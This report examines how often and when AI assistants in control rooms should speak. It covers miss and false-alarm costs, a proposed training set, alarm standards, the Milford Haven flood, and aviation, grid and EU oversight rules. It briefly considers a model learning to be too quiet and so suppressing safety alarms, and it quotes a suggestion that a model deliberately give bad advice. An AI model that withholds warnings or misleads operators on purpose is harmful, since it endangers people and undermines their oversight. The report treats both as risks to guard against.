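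Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 decisions, and silence is right in 9,900 of them. An assistant that never speaks is 99% accurate but misses all 100 problems. The table compares it with two other hypothetical assistants, counting a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Assistant | Problems reported | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 2,000 |
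| Cautious | 30 of 100 | 8 | 99.2% | 43.5% | 1,408 |
| Eager | 80 of 100 | 200 | 97.8% | 42.1% | 600 |

The eager assistant has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest total cost. F1 doesn't reflect the difference in cost either, because it doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The eager assistant has a lower total cost than the cautious one whenever a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. Developers should therefore report misses and false alarms separately and state the cost they assigned to each.

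A test set in which half the turns call for silence can also mislead. If ProACT replied on 39.3% of the turns that called for silence in a control room where 99% of turns did, it would send 389 needless messages and about seven needed ones in every 1,000 turns. The real rate of needless replies might be lower, since many quiet moments in a control room are easier to judge than a turn in a meeting.

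### A proposed training set for a control room

This untested proposal combines these methods. Licensed operators would run normal and emergency sessions in a training simulator without the assistant. Software would record the displays, alarms, conversations and actions, then replay each session, stopping wherever an assistant might have spoken and at random quiet moments. At each stop, the operator from that session and two colleagues would see only what was known at the time and choose a label.

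| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed now | The operator seems unaware, and waiting could do harm | Two aircraft will be too close in two minutes, and the controller hasn't acted |
| Later | The message is useful, but a better moment is likely | A line may overload in two hours, and the operator is on the phone |
| Never | The message is wrong, unimportant or about something the crew is already handling | Two operators are already discussing the overload |

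For "later", they would also mark the earliest and latest useful times, as people did for PITCH and FLUID. Ordinary recordings can't supply these labels by themselves because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a human instructor's silence doesn't prove that a message would have been inappropriate. An operator who overlooked a fault in the simulator may also overlook it in the replay, so the instructors who planted the faults should check the labels.

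Experienced operators and trainees would need separate labels. In FLUID's recordings, a message was necessary for only 12.9% of completed steps among people who could mostly work alone, compared with 65.9% among people who depended on an instructor.

A small timing model would then train on the labels, with separate costs for mistakes:

total cost = sum of the costs of false alarms + sum of the costs of misses

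The penalty for a false alarm might be 1 point in a quiet period and 10 during a readback. The penalty for missing a minor equipment fault might be 20 points, and for missing a conflict between aircraft, 1,000. Operators and safety staff would have to agree on the figures. Horvitz's rule could use the same penalties to set the threshold for speaking, and an attention budget could limit routine messages.

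An assistant would rarely need to send a message, so developers might train the model on equal numbers of moments that need a message and moments that don't. They would then have to correct the model's probabilities for the real frequency, or the assistant would speak far too often. If the model gives a 90% chance that a message is needed, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one moment in 100 really needs a message, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

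The tests should include types of fault that are absent from the training data. For example, developers could train the model on line failures and test it on a frozen alarm system. Splitting the recordings at random would put nearly identical faults in the training and test sets and make the model look better than it is.

Testing for rare faults would also take many runs. If the model misses none in 30 independent runs, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 runs without a miss. Developers should also test the model on long, uneventful shifts to get a realistic false alarm rate. Existing alarms for the most dangerous faults should stay in place, so that a model that has learned to be too quiet can't suppress them.

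### What may not transfer to a control room

A model trained on casual chat could learn to stay silent too long for a control room. If an assistant suggests a restaurant ten minutes late, the group can usually still change its plan, but a warning that comes after two aircraft have passed too close is too late for the controller to act on. ProACT also looks for signs of trouble in what people write, and a power grid may be failing when nobody in the room has mentioned it.

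None of these studies measured a safety outcome. They compared models' outputs with labels, checked when messages arrived or scored performance on short tasks. Yang and colleagues, who built ProAgent, acknowledge that a timely response to a recorded video doesn't show any physical benefit. A recording can't change in response to the assistant, so it can't show whether a message would have helped someone or made them forget another task. The training set proposed above has the same weakness, so an assistant trained on it would still need live simulator trials with deferred tasks.

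People also disagree about timing, as the PITCH group chats showed. If one person prefers the start of a conversation and another the end, averaging their answers gives the middle, which might suit neither of them. Training on both answers would be better.

If two operators label a safety warning "never" and a third labels it "needed now", the third may have spotted a danger that the others missed. Training on the majority label would teach the model to stay silent in that situation, so the three operators should review the recording together before anyone uses it.

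## Which rules already limit interruptions in control rooms?

Existing rules and guidance limit how often a plant's alarms go off and discourage chat on duty, but they hardly cover work-related messages from an assistant. European aviation guidance comes closest, because it advises that a spoken assistant stay silent when speaking would interfere with the user's work. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't limit the timing or number of messages.

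### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

A morning thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and overfilled part of the flare system, where a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, according to the official report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

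In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had split the alarms equally and spent five seconds on each, they would have needed more than 11 minutes. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a stream of alarms that had lasted five hours.

HSE concluded that many of the alarms were unnecessary and that they hid the ones that could have shown operators what was going wrong. The priority labels were little help because 87% of the alarms had high priority.

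### One alarm every ten minutes

Three documents now guide how process plants manage alarms. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The other two are formal standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the international standard IEC 62682.

The rules for alarms differ in how binding they are. *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the engineering company ABB, explains that IEC 62682 contains requirements a plant can comply with, while EEMUA 191 is only guidance. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the regulator HSE, recognises the British version of IEC 62682 as good practice. ABB also cites the EU's Seveso III directive, which requires sites with major accident hazards to have procedures for managing alarms, but the passage ABB quotes sets no maximum alarm rate.

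*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), collects the recommended figures from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since replaced its 2013 edition.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes, steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
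| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the measurement recover before the next alarm. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 128 alarms in ten minutes, nearly 13 times the flood threshold.

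An acceptable average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms. If 72 alarms arrived in ten minutes and none in the rest of a 12-hour shift, the average would be one every ten minutes. If this happened once a month, the plant would also be in flood for far less than 1% of the time. The highest number of alarms in any ten minutes would reveal the problem. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they are most useful.

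### The review each alarm has to pass

Under ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, an alarm must indicate something abnormal "requiring a timely response". The EEMUA definition that ABB quotes leaves out those words, but one of EEMUA's aims for an alarm review is that every alarm has a defined response. HSE also expects operators to have time to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. By these tests, a plant shouldn't have an alarm for a pump that has stopped as planned.

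In a review that engineers call rationalisation, a team from several disciplines compares each proposed alarm with the plant's written alarm policy, decides whether to keep it, sets its priority and records the reason. Priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with the few that go off most often. The team can also calculate how many of the past month's alarms would have sounded under the proposed changes. Before operators use an assistant, developers could test it the same way, by replaying a month of plant data and counting its messages.

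### Does an assistant's message count as an alarm?

An unrequested message from an AI assistant can count as an alarm. The ISA and IEC definition covers any audible or visible signal, whether a horn or a sentence, of an abnormal condition that requires a prompt response from the operator. *When is an "alarm" not an alarm?*, by the safety consultancy exida, describes the other categories in ISA's terminology.

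| Category | Meaning | Possible message from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | An abnormal condition that needs a timely response | "Tank pressure is falling. Switch to manual control." |
| Alert | An abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't qualify as an alarm | "This bearing is running warmer than last week." |
| Prompt | A part of normal operation that needs a timely response | "Approve the next start-up step?" |
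| Notice | Anything that doesn't need a timely response | "The start-up sequence has finished." |

Predictions are harder to classify as alarms or alerts. According to a 2012 ISA report, excerpted in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, notifications from predictive models are often alerts, either because they aren't immediately urgent or because the system can't handle them as alarms. Honeywell's forecast of a pressure dip in 12 minutes could be an alarm if the operator had to act at once, and an alert if there was time to wait. Software limits are a poor reason to choose the milder category, since the operator loses the same time either way.

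The category matters because the recommended rates apply only to alarms. An assistant could send 30 alerts in ten minutes without the plant recording an alarm flood, and even far fewer could take up much of the operator's time. In the video tests described earlier, ProAgent in its general role sent 1.8 needless messages every ten minutes, nearly twice the target for all of a plant's alarms combined.

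ISA has begun to fill this gap with a guidance document, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), which covers alerts, prompts and notices to operators and other staff. ISA presents it partly as a way to prevent unnecessary distractions. *Alarm Systems* (2024), the latest edition of EEMUA's guidance document EEMUA 191, also has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts.

A language model is also harder to review than a fixed alarm, because a team can approve the alarm, its wording and the response it calls for in advance, but can't approve every sentence a model might write. The team could instead approve the conditions that trigger a message and the actions the model may recommend. It would also need to check for duplicates, because an assistant that explains an alarm while the horn is sounding gives the operator two signals about one fault.

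These alarm documents are for process industries such as refining and chemicals. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures, so an air traffic centre shouldn't simply adopt the rate of one alarm every ten minutes.

### Quiet below 10,000 feet

The best-known rule on conversation is the sterile cockpit rule for airline pilots, which the FAA introduced in 1981. In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines crew chatted about politics and used cars while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed short of the runway, killing more than 70 people.

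*Flight crewmember duties*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars airlines from requiring pilots to do anything during a critical phase of flight that isn't needed to operate the aircraft safely. Pilots also can't do anything during these phases that could distract a crew member, such as eating a meal or having a non-essential conversation. Critical phases include taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising.

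The rule therefore controls timing. A cockpit assistant that followed it could warn of a wrong flap setting during the approach, but would have to save news about passengers' connecting flights for later. It could apply the rule by reading the altitude directly, without estimating the pilots' workload.

Altitude is a rough guide, though. A long wait on a taxiway counts as a critical phase, while an emergency at 35,000 feet doesn't. The rule also sets no limit on essential messages, so ten safety warnings in a minute would be allowed.

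Control rooms can't easily copy the sterile cockpit rule because their work has fewer clear beginnings and ends. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute passes 10,000 feet in about five minutes, and the pilots can then resume nonessential conversation. An air traffic controller's sector may have one aircraft climbing, another descending and a third changing course for hours.

### Distraction rules for controllers

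The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* requires US air traffic supervisors to aim to reduce or eliminate distractions from tasks and equipment that aren't needed for operations. An older version of the FAA's instructions was more specific about timing. If a task that was neither urgent nor operationally necessary, such as bidding for work schedules or leave, became distracting, supervisors had to postpone it or move it elsewhere.

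In 2006, a controller in Lexington, Kentucky, cleared an airliner for take-off and turned away to count traffic, an administrative job. He didn't see the crew line up on the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. The accident led the NTSB to recommend banning extra duties such as traffic counts while a controller has moving aircraft to look after, according to *Watch Supervision*, an FAA notice to facilities. The current instructions are looser and allow administrative work as long as it doesn't harm operational duties.

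The NTSB blamed the pilots for the accident and found that their off-topic conversation while taxiing had contributed to it. The quiet cockpit rule was 25 years old by then. People can break such a rule without noticing, a risk that developers can reduce for an assistant by building a timing rule into its software.

Air traffic controllers and their managers must switch off phones and other personal devices before they enter the operational area. The controllers' union, NATCA, ran a campaign with the FAA urging them to leave the devices outside (NATCA, 2017).

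These rules separate operational matters from everything else. Nearly all of an assistant's messages would be operational, so a supervisor enforcing the rules would have little reason to stop them. None of the rules limits how many operational messages a controller may receive.

### Reactors, grids and pipelines

In 1981, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised plants to ban potentially distracting activities in the control room, including radio, television, games and recreational reading. The advice resembles the quiet cockpit rule but applies all the time, and it does not limit messages about the plant.

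NERC's communication standard, COM-002-4, requires companies that direct the grid to have protocols for spoken operating instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of part of the grid. The person receiving an instruction repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, and the person who gave it either confirms the repetition or gives the instruction again. Discussions of possible remedies don't count as operating instructions.

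An assistant's suggestion to reduce a power station's output would therefore not need repeating back. When the operator phoned the station with the command, that exchange would need all three steps. An assistant that spoke during the second step would cause the same problem as one that talked over a pilot's readback. COM-002-4 doesn't require other people or systems to stay quiet during the exchange, but the three steps form a pattern that speech software could recognise.

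US pipeline regulations come closer to limiting an operator's total load. At least once a calendar year, a pipeline company must review the content and volume of everything directed at each control room operator to make sure they have enough time to analyse alarms and respond. An assistant's messages would presumably count, whatever their category. The regulations set no maximum, and a yearly review could easily miss a ten-minute overload.

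### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 has no rule on when or how often a system may send messages.

Whether the duty covers an assistant depends on the control room and on what the assistant does there.

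| Control room | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Power grid | Covered if the assistant is a safety component in the supply of electricity |
| Nuclear plant | Probably covered on the same terms, although the list of high-risk uses doesn't name nuclear plants |
| Refinery or chemical plant | Generally not on the list, but an assistant could be covered as a safety component of regulated equipment |
| Air traffic control | Not covered directly, since the list includes road traffic but not air traffic; the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI |

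A chatbot that only defines terms, like the one MISO piloted, would probably not be a safety component. An assistant that warns of overloads is more likely to be one, but the operator's existing alarms may do the same job, and lawyers could argue about which performs the safety function.

No control room has to meet the EU's human oversight duty yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

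Developers could meet the duty in ways that increase interruptions. Requiring the operator to approve every action gives a person nominal control but produces a stream of prompts. An operator who gets dozens an hour may start approving them without reading. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a researcher at Norway's Halden project asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight."

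### European guidance on working with AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team. One design objective for assistants that use spoken language is to leave room for others to speak and to keep silent when speaking would hinder the user.

Under another objective, the developer should decide when explanations appear, taking into account how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. An assistant for controllers could then give a two-word warning immediately and explain the reasons only when asked.

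EASA's concept paper covers timing, but it sets no limit on the number of messages and no test for when silence is needed. A developer could meet the objective by blocking speech during radio calls or by training a model to time messages, and the two systems could behave very differently. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach to trustworthy AI into more formal specifications.

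### US nuclear and grid regulators

In 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published principles for developing AI systems. The principles are advisory and don't limit how often an assistant can send messages. NUREG-0700, the NRC's detailed guide for reviewing control room interfaces, covers alarm design. An assistant added to a licensed control room would presumably need this kind of review.

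Bye argues that safety requirements should stay the same whether or not a system contains AI. In his view, a model that is right 94% of the time might be acceptable elsewhere, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. He also distinguishes AI that engineers use offline from AI that influences the plant in real time. A language model that searches old incident reports for engineers raises few regulatory concerns, but the same model would need much closer scrutiny if it used those reports to advise operators during a shift.

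He also worries that operators who only monitor will lose the ability to step in. As a "wild idea" for preventing this, he suggests having a language model mix good and bad advice at random so that operators stay alert. Doing this with unprompted warnings would be risky, because false alarms can slow people down even when they expect them.

NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in the US after the 2003 blackout, but they don't limit how often an AI assistant may address an operator. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advice to the industry. Choi and colleagues list certification among the problems developers must still solve before grid companies can use generative AI responsibly.
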